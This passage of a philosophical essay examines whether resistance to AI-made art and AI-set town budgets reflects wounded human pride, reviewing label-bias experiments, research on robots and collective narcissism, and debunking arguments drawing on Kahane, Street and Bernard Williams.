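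People could also change their reasons for thinking humanity is great. In the Chinese experiments, reading about capable robots lowered ratings of agency but not of emotions and desires, so people may find it easier to give up the claim that humans are the cleverest than that they feel the most. Colin might give up the first claim without becoming any more secure. He could accept that the software is better at the budget, insist that only humans truly care about one another, and be just as resentful when a patient at the town's clinic says that the chatbot listened better than the nurse.

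## Bias against AI-made art and humanlike robots, 2023–2026

To find out how people judge AI's work, psychologists often show everyone the same picture but tell some of them that a person made it and others that AI did. Any difference in the ratings must then come from the label. In most of these experiments, people rate the picture lower when they think AI made it. Perhaps they are protecting a belief that humans are special, but there are several other explanations, most of which would also apply to people who take no particular pride in being human.

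### One picture, two labels

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with a total of 1,708 people. Participants liked the same work more, found it more creative and felt more awe when it was labeled as human-made. Millet and colleagues proposed that the AI label makes a work seem less creative, so it inspires less awe and people like it less.

An experiment of this kind gives good evidence that the label changes people's ratings, but much weaker evidence about the order of the later steps, because creativity, awe and liking are all self-reported. A listener may call a song uncreative because she finds it dull, which is the reverse of the proposed order.

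The label had a larger effect on people with anthropocentric creativity beliefs, Millet and colleagues' term for the view that creativity is uniquely human. They argue that AI art threatens the belief that artistic creativity is one of the last things that sets humans apart, and that people rate the art lower to protect that belief. The UBC News headline *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) presents this interpretation as a finding, although the experiments varied the label and not the threat.

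A simpler explanation for the stronger effect among people who believe only humans can be creative is that this belief requires them to rate AI's work low for creativity, even if AI doesn't bother them. The belief may be wrong, but the low ratings don't show that they are defending it.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Before rating the art, some participants would write about something other than creativity they think makes humans special, such as the way we raise children. If people mark AI art down to protect human uniqueness, this reassurance should reduce their need to do so, and the gap between ratings of art labeled as AI-made and human-made should shrink. If they are only applying a belief about creativity, the writing task should make little difference.

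### Looking for the threat

Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, measured threat directly. They divided 470 American participants into three groups. One saw a picture labelled as AI-made, another saw the same picture credited to an invented human painter, and the third saw no picture. The AI label lowered appreciation from 4.93 to 4.32 out of 7, or about half a standard deviation. But threat to human identity was almost the same in all three groups, at 3.73 with the AI label, 3.75 with the human label and 3.78 with no picture. Threat to jobs and livelihoods also differed little between the groups.

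The threat account could still be right, because participants rated the picture before they answered the questions about threat, and marking it down may already have reassured them. If so, the people who marked it down most should have ended up feeling the least threatened. Those who liked the "AI" picture less actually felt slightly more identity threat, though the correlation of −0.12 could easily be due to chance. This doesn't rule out reassurance, because the people who marked the picture down most may also have felt the most threatened to begin with. Asking half the participants about threat first, and the other half about the picture first, would test this explanation.

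The result also conflicts with that of Gabbiadini and colleagues, who found that the basketball video increased identity threat when people believed AI had made it. Malecki and colleagues suggest that their participants may have thought of a picture generator as a tool, because a person has to tell it what to draw.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, tried to make AI seem more threatening. They asked 120 Chinese students to choose between paintings in pairs, one labelled as the work of a company's artists and the other as AI's. Half the students read that the company wanted the AI to help its artists, and the other half read that it might cut the number of artists if the AI did well. The second group chose the "AI" paintings much less often, and the two groups' preferences differed by 1.26 standard deviations.

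Zhang and colleagues think this may reflect the rejection of an out-group. But the students in the second group had reason to believe that choosing the AI painting could put someone out of work. Someone who felt sorry for the illustrators but cared nothing for humanity's standing would have made the same choice. Threat alone can't explain the whole bias, because even the students who read that the software would help artists chose the "human" painting more often.

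AI systems show the bias too. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 AI models to evaluate passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions written by the AI model GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. The labels shifted people's judgements by 13.7 percentage points in favour of writing labelled as human, and the models' judgements by 34.3 points. The models are not human, so the bias cannot come from their own pride in being human. Haverals suggests that they absorbed it from human culture during training, so it could still have started with people's hurt pride. But people also absorb opinions from their culture, and a student who has heard that machine writing is soulless can repeat that judgement without sharing the feelings behind it.

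### Other reasons to prefer human work

People may value a work for the effort behind it. Zhang and colleagues told 60 students about "SuperPainter", an invented AI model that had cost 500 million yuan and usually took 30 to 40 minutes to make a picture. The students thought it put in more effort than ordinary AI and rated its paintings more creative, beautiful and refined, though they did not like them more. Paintings with a human label were still rated highest on every measure. Effort may explain part of the bias, but an expensive model also sounds like a better one, and the experiment can't separate the effect of perceived effort from that of perceived quality.

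Another possibility is that people want art to put them in touch with someone else's feelings, and have little reason to look for feelings in a picture if they believe nobody felt anything while making it. In a further experiment, 85 students said they paid more attention to a painting's emotional expression when it was labeled as human-made, and this statistically accounted for part of their higher ratings. Zhang and colleagues also tried to control attention by asking some students to concentrate on emotion and others on technique, but the instructions didn't work, so the evidence linking attention to ratings is only correlational.

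Provenance, an object's history, can matter to people even when they can't see it in the object. A collector will pay far more for an original Rembrandt than for a perfect copy, even though the copy doesn't threaten her identity.

Concern for artists' livelihoods may also contribute to the bias. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that experience in the visual arts made no reliable difference to how participants judged labelled paintings, so fear for one's own income is unlikely to be the main cause. But people can also worry about other people's incomes, as the students who chose between paintings may have done.

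Finally, people may object that AI companies trained their software on artists' work without permission. Horton and colleagues mention artists who have taken legal action after finding that AI programs could copy their styles. Colin has a similar complaint about the treasurers whose old ledgers went into the budgeting software. Such a complaint is about the use of particular people's work, and it would be fair even if humanity were not exceptional.

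Several of these explanations may be true of the same person. The table lists ways researchers might tell them apart, using the same pictures throughout.

| Explanation | What researchers could change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting human uniqueness | Some participants first affirm another way in which humans are special | The bias shrinks |
| Effort | Both makers spend the same stated time and trouble | The bias shrinks |
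| Contact with a person | Some pictures record a private grief, others are wallpaper patterns | The bias is larger for the pictures about grief |
| Provenance | A person and a machine each make a perfect copy of a human painting | People mark both copies down equally |
| Livelihoods | The AI's owner pays displaced artists their full income | The bias shrinks |
| Consent | The artists agreed to the training and received payment | The bias shrinks |

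The last two tests need care because paying artists also recognises them. If the bias shrank, researchers would have to check whether private payments reduced it as much as public thanks. Someone like Colin should respond more to the thanks.

### How comparison changes the ratings

Seeing art labeled as AI-made may raise people's opinion of human art. Horton and colleagues ran six experiments with 2,965 participants. In one of them, 789 people each rated two paintings. They found a second painting with a human label more creative if the first had an AI label than if both had human labels. The researchers found the same pattern with a representative sample of 709 Americans and a larger set of images.

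Human-made paintings could gain from following AI-made ones because people close ranks against a rival. In experiments by Jackson and colleagues, thinking about robots made people feel closer to other humans. The gain could also be an ordinary contrast effect, in which people judge a painting by comparison with the one before it. Researchers could test this by replacing the AI with a six-year-old. If a professional's painting gained just as much from following a child's, loyalty to the species would not be needed to explain the effect.

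The bias against AI also looks larger when people can compare pictures labelled as AI-made with pictures labelled as human-made. Horton and colleagues had 119 people rate pictures with both kinds of label. Participants rated the AI-labelled pictures lower on everything from colour to likely price, by about half a standard deviation overall. More than 70 per cent said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without labels. In the next experiment, each participant saw only one kind of label. The AI label still made pictures seem less skilful and less expensive, but it no longer reliably affected ratings of qualities such as colourfulness and complexity.

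*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of many such experiments. Learning that AI was involved had a moderate negative effect on judgements of meaning and skill (26 studies), and a small one on feelings such as liking and awe (27 studies). Six studies also showed a small effect on how people saw basic features such as colour and shape. The results varied so much between studies that De Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed part of how people respond to art. Malecki and colleagues also cite two studies, from 2019 and 2020, in which an AI label made no difference to appreciation.

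*Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was stronger among older people, and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that it may fade, as hostility to photography did after the nineteenth century. De Rooij also warned that many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, which may make viewers think of AI replacing human artists in a way that showing an artist using AI as a tool would not. Such experiments may therefore measure reactions to the idea of replacement as much as reactions to the picture.

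Familiarity seems to matter too. Xiong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, found less bias among Chinese students who had more exposure to AI or who studied science and technology. Without labels, students rated AI's oil paintings about as creative as human ones, and its three-line poems higher. When asked to guess who had made each work, they were right for 55 per cent of the poems and 41 per cent of the paintings, the latter below chance. They rated works lower when they guessed that AI had made them, regardless of who actually made them.

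In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people who had taken a test on a popular blog, judging which of 50 pictures were by humans and naming a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This held for both AI and human pictures.

People may enjoy a picture more once they have decided that a human made it, or they may infer a human maker because the picture moves them. Chen and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in an earlier experiment on poetry, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. Each extra point on a seven-point scale made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written it. They also rated the AI poems higher on average.

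Among the blog's readers, those most hostile to AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent among those who liked AI art most. In every group, at least a third of people chose an AI picture that they believed was made by a human. If someone assumes that humans made every unlabelled picture she loves and that AI made the dull ones, she will keep finding confirmation that only humans make beautiful things. A flattering belief that nothing corrects fits Fromm's account of narcissism. But she could also have formed the belief reasonably, since until recently it was safe to assume that a beautiful painting had a human painter.

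### Robots with human abilities

It is hard to say how good a machine would have to be at making pictures before people should treat it like a human artist. Research on robots considers the extreme case by asking people to imagine machines that can do everything humans can. Schmitt (2020) predicted in *Speciesism* that even perfect robots would face a bias. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested this in six experiments in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*.

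In one study, some participants saw a photograph of a woman and read that she worked in a pharmacy. Others saw the same photograph and read that it showed an advanced robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, people expected to be more comfortable shopping in a pharmacy with the human (9.11) than in one with the robot (5.35). They also rated the human higher on having consciousness and a soul (8.60 against 1.68).

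The next experiment described the robot's abilities more explicitly. Participants read that it would be indistinguishable from a human in every way, could pass for one in long conversations and could do everything human employees do at work. They still rated a shop staffed by the robot lower than one staffed by a human (5.27 against 6.83), so the bias persists when researchers describe the abilities as equal. But participants also rated the robot far below the human on qualities such as consciousness and empathy (1.72 against 7.01). Once De Freitas and colleagues accounted for these ratings and for whether people saw the employee as a living organism, ratings of the two shops no longer differed reliably.

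It is therefore unclear whether people would prefer the human if they believed the robot had the same inner life. Their doubts about its consciousness may not be prejudice, because philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious, and passing for human in conversation doesn't prove that it is. *Humans First*, a set of six studies with 2,217 people, found that most participants put humans ahead of animals even when told that the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. This is better evidence of a preference for the species itself, although participants may not have fully believed what they were told about the animals either.

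De Freitas and colleagues also adapted the Speciesism Scale to robots. Two days after answering it, participants rated a shop employee described as either a human or a perfect robot. The 65 per cent with higher scores rated the robot 1.27 points lower than the human, while the rest showed no reliable difference. However, when participants first thought the employee was human and then learned it was a robot, they rated it lower regardless of their score, perhaps because they felt tricked.

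In one experiment, people watched a video in which a professor argued either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could have minds were more comfortable with a robot in a shop than the other group (5.11 against 3.88), even though they also saw robots as blurring the line between humans and machines more than the other group did (5.06 against 4.08). If people disliked robots mainly because robots blur that line, the first group should have been less comfortable.

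In the other study, 519 people read about a robot physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Some also read that such robots worked in radioactive mines, where the radiation eventually killed them. These participants thought the robot was less able to understand harm to itself (40 out of 100, compared with 47 among people who read nothing about its work) and felt less moral concern for it (35 compared with 51). Working in a mine doesn't change what a robot can understand, so participants seem to have adopted a belief that made the robot's treatment easier to accept. Kahane calls this kind of cause off track, but the motive looks more like avoiding guilt than defending humanity's greatness.

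### From paintings to budgets

In a label experiment, people rate the quality of the same work under different labels. A dispute over authorship in the wide sense is about who should decide, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on how good the decision is. For example, Ruth might give the same budget the same rating under two different labels. She would then count as unbiased, but she would still vote against the council's plan.

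One experiment suggests that people who mark down AI's art may judge its practical work more evenly. Zhang and colleagues asked 102 students to rate possible uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin. The AI label had no reliable effect on how novel or useful the students found the ideas. The evidence for no effect was weak for novelty, where the results were about twice as likely if the label made no difference as if it made one, and stronger for usefulness, where they were about five times as likely. A town budget is more like these ideas than like a painting, but the students only rated suggestions, and nobody asked them whether AI should choose which ones to carry out.

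Zhang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that rating AI paintings lower might be a rational way of "safeguarding their perceived primacy and agency". But a low rating can't show whether a person was thinking of protecting their rank, their agency, or neither.

Researchers could study the wide sense more directly by giving everyone the same budget and the same results, varying who made the decision and who got the credit, and asking participants whether they accepted the arrangement. People like Colin should care most about who got the credit, and people like Ruth about who made the decision. If the same participants also rated paintings with human and AI labels, researchers could see whether those who rate AI art lower tend to react like Colin, like Ruth, or like neither.

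## The case for debunking the defensive attachment

Psychologists have not shown that hurt pride explains why people resist AI authorship. Even if it does explain some people's resistance, they may also have good reasons for it. Kahane mentions a medical theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if the theory is correct, anyone who wants to refute Marx still has to find a flaw in the reasons he gave. Someone who dismisses a belief merely because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy.

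Some origins do make a belief unjustified, though, such as a coin toss, which has no connection with the truth. A debunking argument against people like Colin has to show that their need for recognition produced their belief in a similar way, and didn't just prompt them to think about the question, as an illness might prompt a philosopher.

### Filling in the premises

In Colin's case, the causal premise is that his need for recognition explains why he thinks humans should remain the authors. The justification premise is that this need would have led him to the same belief whether or not human authorship had any value. The causal premise is a strong claim, because Colin could be vain and want humans in charge without his vanity explaining why he wants it.

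A dispute about animals shows how hard this is to establish. Jaquet, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, traced the belief that humans matter more than animals to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Most meat-eaters think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, and they can ease their discomfort by deciding that animals matter less. Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, replied that people may already believe humans matter more, and that the discomfort only strengthens the belief.

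The same could be true of Colin. Perhaps he has thought since his schooldays that people should govern themselves, and the gushing newspapers only made him angry enough to say so at a meeting. It wouldn't settle the matter if researchers insulted humanity and found that people then resisted AI more, because hurt pride would increase resistance whether it had created the belief or only strengthened it. The researchers would also have to find out whether the resistance disappears when people get the recognition they want.

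Colin may also have good reasons. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares ethics with mathematics. Explaining a competent mathematician's beliefs purely by their causes would leave out that she recognised good reasons for them, and the same may be true of some moral beliefs. Kahane distinguishes reasons that really support a belief from rationalisation, in which a person chooses reasons to suit the motive behind the belief. If Colin is rationalising, he might complain about software bugs until somebody fixes them, then object about accountability instead and stay just as opposed.

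The justification premise is easier to support. Colin wants applause for humans, but they could get it without being the authors, for example if the machine set the budget in secret. He might become enthusiastic about AI if newspapers called the software humanity's greatest invention. His view of who should set the budget would then depend on the headlines, even though the value of self-government had not changed.

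Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, describes a similar problem on a much larger scale. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, favouring values that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Realists think that some truths about value hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. Street argues that if those truths did not influence selection, people who rely on their evolved values could arrive at the truth only by luck, like sailors who set out for Bermuda but let the wind and tides determine their course.

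Street argues that people can't reliably correct their values by thinking if natural selection has distorted nearly all of them, because they would be examining some values by relying on others that are no more trustworthy. Colin is in a better position, since vanity has presumably distorted only some of his values. He could consider cases in which humanity's reputation isn't at stake, such as whether parents should name their own child if a machine would choose a nicer name. If he still wants people to decide, his belief has some support that doesn't come from pride.

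### Colin's opposition as evidence

We can make the reasoning more exact with some invented probabilities. Suppose a councillor has no idea whether it matters that humans set the budget, so she gives this a probability of 0.50. She then hears that a resident opposes the plan. Call the probability that he would oppose it a if human authorship matters, and b if it doesn't. Because she started at 0.50, her new probability that human authorship matters is

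a / (a + b)

The table applies this to three residents.

| Who opposes the plan | Chance of opposing it if human authorship matters (a) | Chance of opposing it if it doesn't (b) | Councillor's new probability that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narcissist | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Someone whose attitude follows reasons | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Someone equally likely to be either | 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.58 |

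The narcissist's opposition barely changes her view, because he would very probably have opposed the plan anyway. The other resident is less likely to oppose it overall, but his opposition is much better evidence because it depends more on whether human authorship matters.

The last row shows the effect of debunking. If the councillor can't tell what sort of person is objecting, she should move to 0.58. If she then learns that he is a narcissist, she should go back down to 0.51, but she has no reason to go below 0.50, because his narcissism doesn't make human authorship any less valuable.

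She would learn more if the narcissist supported the plan. By the same invented figures, he supports it with probability 0.10 if human authorship matters and 0.15 if it doesn't, so his support should lower her credence that human authorship matters to 0.40.

It would take about twelve narcissists to move the councillor as far as one person who follows reasons, and that assumes each came to oppose the plan independently. Residents of one town read the same newspapers, so in practice it would take more. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's related point that if everybody would have an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that everybody has it is no reason to think it justified.

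The calculation treats Colin's attitude as evidence of something separate from it, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. But antirealists such as Street think that truths about value depend on people's attitudes, so on their view, wanting human authorship might be part of what makes it valuable. Kahane therefore argues that debunking arguments of this kind work only against people who believe that truths about value are independent of attitudes.

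Colin couldn't escape all criticism by becoming an antirealist. Street describes an antirealist view on which a person's reasons depend on the judgements she would hold after reflecting and making them fit together, so she can be mistaken about what she has reason to do. If Colin reflected and found that he would be happy with a budget set by a machine and signed by a human, he would discover that he had always cared about humans getting credit for the budget and not much about whether they set it.

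Nobody has measured probabilities like those in the table, and measuring them directly would be hard because people disagree about when human authorship matters. But researchers could ask the same participants about decisions where the case for self-government is strong, such as how to spend taxes, and decisions where it is very weak, such as when a drainage pump should switch on. If people who crave recognition for humanity resisted AI about equally in both cases, while others resisted it mainly over taxes, this would support the justification premise.

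### Do collective narcissists resist reasons?

Until someone runs such a study, the best evidence comes from research on nations. Jaquet points out in *Speciesism and Tribalism* that we can recognise an unreliable way of forming beliefs by the many false beliefs it has produced, as with horoscopes. If collective narcissism has often led people to reject good evidence, we have reason to distrust it as a guide to AI.

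Golec de Zavala (2025), in *Narcissism of Science Denial*, surveyed 3,856 adults, in one American sample and three Polish ones. The 800 Americans rated two statements about experts, including one that ordinary people's opinions are worth more than those of experts and politicians. The Poles rated four, such as "Science lies" and "Scientists don't actually know more than ordinary people". In every sample, people who were more narcissistic about their nation agreed more with the statements, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.43. National narcissism was the strongest predictor of science denial, ahead of low education and political conservatism.

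People who were glad to belong to their nation also agreed slightly more with the statements (correlations of 0.12 to 0.20), but the relationship became negative in all four samples after adjusting for narcissism. In the American sample, the negative relationship was no longer reliable once Golec de Zavala also adjusted for education, politics, personality and other individual differences.

These results make it more plausible that a need for recognition makes people worse at following evidence. But even the strongest correlation leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation in science denial unexplained. The statements also measure distrust of people in power. One Polish statement is that scientists and politicians conspire to control ordinary people, and somebody who has lost faith in the government might agree with it without having anything against science.

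The surveys can't show which attitude came first either. Golec de Zavala acknowledges that people may adopt beliefs about their nation to justify an existing distrust of science. The evidence about behaviour is mixed. In one of the Polish samples, national narcissism was indirectly associated, through science denial, with being unvaccinated against COVID-19 and following fewer health rules. But Golec de Zavala also cites a 2022 study that found collective narcissists more compliant during the pandemic.

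Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, ran an experiment closer to Colin's situation, since the arguments came from a machine. They had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds, either about government surveillance or about whether social media makes people stupid. Some participants read that the chatbot came from an American company, others that it came from a Chinese one. The AI model was the same in both cases, and the researchers had instructed it to argue against whatever the participant believed.

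On average, participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those who were more narcissistic about their nation moved less. Liu and colleagues had expected them to resist the "Chinese" chatbot in particular, but they resisted both chatbots about equally, as if they disliked changing their minds whatever the source. Narcissism accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how far people moved.

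Standing firm can be a reasonable response to an argument. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people for and against each statement, and the chatbot always took the opposite side, so it must have argued against the better answer with some participants, who were right to keep their view. The experiment also can't show whether narcissists were resisting the machine or the arguments, because no one debated a human.

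Narcissism about a nation is also very different from narcissism about humanity. A nationalist can dismiss scientists as an arrogant elite with no loyalty to the country. Someone narcissistic about humanity might regard science as the best proof of human greatness and be prouder of Isaac Newton than of any general. He might trust scientists more than most people do, at least until AI began to outdo them. The chatbot debates don't help much here, because neither topic concerned humanity's standing or who should make decisions.

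Even good evidence about narcissists in general would not settle the case against a particular person. Before dismissing Colin, the council would have to show that hurt pride explains his own beliefs, not just those of the average person with his questionnaire score.

### If the argument succeeds

Even if the council could show this, it would not have shown that Colin is wrong. In Jaquet's example, a woman called Pam comes home and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table, then remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. She can no longer rely on her eyes, but the mushrooms give her no reason to think that her kitchen is free of kangaroos. She would need separate evidence for that, such as a reliable burglar alarm that had stayed silent.

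Exposing Colin's pride gives us a reason to distrust his judgment, but it doesn't show that the town should hand over its budget. To show that, the council would need a separate argument, such as that self-government isn't worth what it costs.

A defender of the debunking argument could reply that this hardly matters. Kahane remarks that people usually look for more support for a view because they already have some reason to think it true. If their only reason turns out to be worthless, it is hard to see why they should keep looking. This reply would be good if Colin were the only person who wanted humans to set the budget, but others have given reasons that don't depend on his pride, such as Heidari and Mohseni's comparison with elections, and the council would have to answer them.

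Colin may also be losing something real. The software's makers did use the treasurers' ledgers, and the council does plan to take a decision away from the residents. Someone who is always looking for slights is an unreliable judge of them, but he may be the first to notice a real one. Kahane allows that an influence with no connection to the truth may draw a person's attention to something he has independent reason to believe.

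Somebody still has to check the council's plan, though, and Colin's anger is no substitute for reading it. A person looking for insults will also miss losses that don't insult anyone. Colin might write three letters about a headline and never notice a clause that lets the software change the budget mid-year.

Debunking can also target people who would like to see humanity humbled. Kahane says that anyone who uses such an argument should first rule out a similar influence on their own belief. Suppose another resident, Martin, lost his job at the town hall years ago and supports the software because he would love to see the clever people there humbled. Suppose also that his figures reverse the narcissist's, so he supports the plan with probability 0.90 if human authorship doesn't matter and 0.85 if it does. His support then lowers the councillor's credence that it matters from 0.50 to about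 0.49. If she hears independently from both him and a narcissist who opposes the plan, her credence stays at 0.50.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers an explanation for successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity. It suggests that people find AI's progress and risks painful to think about, and that an ideology can spread by relieving this discomfort if it presents humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. People who build AI, for example, can then feel that they are on the right side of history.

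In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, one reader objected that somebody could tell a similar story about people who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they know an important secret. The author admitted to somewhat similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom, and replied that questions about value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and many will choose the reasons that suit what they already believe. If that is right, the same suspicion applies to those who want humans to remain the authors, and the only way to tell whether their reasons are good is to examine them.

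## Whether secure attachment to humanity's agency survives the same test

Ruth's position looks much stronger than Colin's at first. She has never said that people budget better than machines, so she has nothing to take back when the software improves, while Colin has to explain each improvement away. She can also accept criticism of the residents. If an auditor shows that they have overspent for ten years, she can agree with his whole report and still want them to decide. Research on nations suggests that people can be attached to a group in this way, since feeling close to other Poles did not by itself make people object to films about Polish crimes.

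Ruth has reasons as well. If the council closes the clinic, residents can demand an explanation and vote the councillors out. Councillors who know this will think twice, but software can't be voted out. She could add that a budget binds even the people who argued against it, and that they have a reason to accept it because they had a say. For the same reasons, she can happily leave the timing of a drainage pump to a machine, since it settles no dispute about what the town should value and anyone can see whether the cellars are dry.

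Accountability only partly justifies Ruth's objection, though. The town could let residents replace the software with a rival product every spring, which would give them about as much power over it as they have over councillors. If Ruth still objected, she would be relying on the belief that self-government is worth having for its own sake, which is the belief to test.

### Comfortable causes

The spread objection is that the debunking that undermines Colin's attachment also undermines Ruth's. Her belief, like his, has several causes that could have produced it whether or not it was true.

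Ruth grew up in a democracy, and would probably think differently if she had grown up at the court of a popular king. Her contentment has causes too. *Missing a beam in thine own eye* (Baba, Cichocka and Cislak, 2023) describes secure identification as coming from satisfied personal needs, such as a sense of control over one's life. Satisfied needs are more pleasant than frustration, but they are no better a guide to the truth, because whether Ruth feels in control of her life has no bearing on who should set the town's taxes.

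Part of her loyalty may need even less explanation. Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel showed how little it takes to make people favour a group. He had 64 schoolboys in Bristol guess how many dots flashed on a screen, then told each boy that he belonged with those who guessed too high or those who guessed too low. Tajfel had actually assigned the groups at random. Each boy then shared out small sums of money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Most gave more to their own group, although they gained nothing themselves.

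In a second experiment, Tajfel told 48 boys that he had grouped them by their taste in modern paintings. One set of choices ranged from 19 points for a boy in their own group and 25 for a boy in the other, through 13 each, to 7 for their own and 1 for the other. Many boys accepted fewer points for their own group so that it would get more than the other. If a group label can have this effect within an afternoon, some of Ruth's warmth toward human beings may come simply from knowing that she is one.

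The boys may have favoured their own group because they expected its other members to do the same for them. The wish to come out ahead is also more like Colin's attitude than Ruth's. She doesn't mind if the machine does better than people, so she would presumably have taken the 19 points and let the other group have 25. Tajfel's experiments help explain why people favour "us", but not why someone would prefer self-government to a better budget.

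Ruth's calm isn't evidence for her view either. An English landowner in 1800 could be entirely secure in his attachment to his class, needing no applause for it and laughing at jokes about squires, and still think that landowners should govern. He might be calm because nobody he socializes with has ever disagreed.

We can compare Ruth with Colin using invented figures again. Suppose someone with Ruth's upbringing would oppose the council's plan with probability 0.90 if human authorship matters and 0.80 if it doesn't. A councillor who starts at 0.50 and hears Ruth's opinion should move to 0.90 / 1.70, or about 0.53. Colin's opinion moved her to 0.51, so on these figures Ruth's opinion is only slightly stronger evidence than his.

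However, an upbringing can also pass on knowledge. Ruth learned long division at school, and nobody distrusts it for that reason, because her teachers would have taught another method if this one gave wrong answers. Some of her faith in self-government may be similar. People have lived under rulers they couldn't remove, and later generations learned from what happened. That history supports accountability as a response to how rulers behave. It gives much less support to keeping self-government when the alternative is a ruler who never behaves badly, because nobody has experienced one.

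The remaining belief is also open to Street's argument about evolution. Animals that let others decide where they went and what they ate would have left fewer descendants, so we would expect people to want control whether or not it has any value of its own. But the argument also undermines the case for the software. The council likes the machine's budget because it would keep the clinic open, and natural selection explains the wish to stay alive at least as well as it explains the wish for control. Anyone who uses this objection against Ruth must explain why it applies to self-government but not to health.

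### Loyalty and the universe

Ruth can also reply that her attachment isn't a belief about an independent fact that she could have got wrong. The British philosopher Bernard Williams developed this idea in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), a lecture published after his death about whether putting humans ahead of animals is a prejudice.

Williams thinks that things are important or unimportant from somebody's point of view, and that human beings are important from ours. He rejects the old assumption that humans also have some definite importance in the universe. Renaissance writers who celebrated human dignity thought this importance was high. Luther thought people were wretched, but that their wretchedness mattered enormously to God. In Williams's view, even someone who looks at the stars and feels that human life is pointless makes the same assumption, because they imagine a scale on which humans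 score very low.

A person can put humans first without claiming that they outrank everything else. Williams gives the example of a burning building. When we hear that there are human beings inside, we send all the help we can because they are human, without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

If Williams is right, Ruth's loyalty is hard to debunk. Suppose a father visits his daughter in hospital because she is his daughter. He would have loved whichever baby the nurses had handed him, but this doesn't show that he has made a mistake. Kahane's doting mother made her mistake later, when her love for her son led her to believe that everything he did was admirable.

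Colin has taken that later step. He believes that humans are exceptional and that others deny them the credit they deserve, and both beliefs could be false. Williams mocks the thought that our finest qualities are "being cheered on by the universe". Colin also wants an audience, but recognition in the newspapers would satisfy him.

Near the end of the lecture, Williams imagines a scenario much like a handover, in which aliens arrive who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that they need to be in charge and that a species too attached to its own ways causes trouble, so they plan to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters are making an ethical appeal to loyalty to one's species,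 and that we already rely on this loyalty whenever we help someone because she is human.

The collaborators might answer that principles any rational being could accept require us to give up our prejudices. Williams replies that the same principles might lead the aliens to conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. The collaborators would then have trouble explaining why they disagreed, and the only question he can see left is "Which side are you on?"

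This is a good challenge to someone who thinks loyalty to humans is irrational, but it doesn't settle Ruth's dispute with the council. A resident who loves her neighbours might want the software in charge because it would keep the clinic open, much as a loyal friend takes a drunk man's car keys. To argue for self-government from loyalty, Ruth also has to claim that running their own affairs is good for people, or that they want to do it and a loyal friend would respect that. The drunk man will want his keys back when he is sober, and a friend who never returned them would not be treating him as an adult.

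Appeals to loyalty also have little force for people who don't feel it. Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against several critics. One of them, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, objects that Williams relies on internalism, the disputed view that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about. If that view is right, Ruth's loyalty gives her a reason to oppose the plan, but it gives none to Martin, who would enjoy seeing the town hall humbled.

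### Reasons for favouring one's own

Other philosophers have looked for a firmer basis for partiality, which means giving some people more weight than others. *Reasons of Love and Moral Thinking* sets out three competing accounts of why we may favour those we love even though everyone has equal moral worth. The reasons come from our own projects in one account, our relationships in another and the loved individuals themselves in the third.

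In *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?*, Niko Kolodny (2010) defends a version of the relationship account that builds from single encounters. You have reason to be grateful to a stranger who once pulled you out of a river, and you have a similar kind of reason when a friend has helped you for twenty years, but this one reflects your whole shared history. It is not obvious why such a history should count for more than all its kindnesses added together, but the account explains why the origin of a feeling might not matter. Ruth's reason to favour her neighbours would lie in what they have done with and for one another, however she came to feel fond of them.

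Basing attachment on shared experience works well for a town, where residents have sat on juries together and paid for one another's medical care. It works less well for humanity, because no one will ever meet most of the people alive. Some people may have had more contact with a chatbot than with people from Peru.

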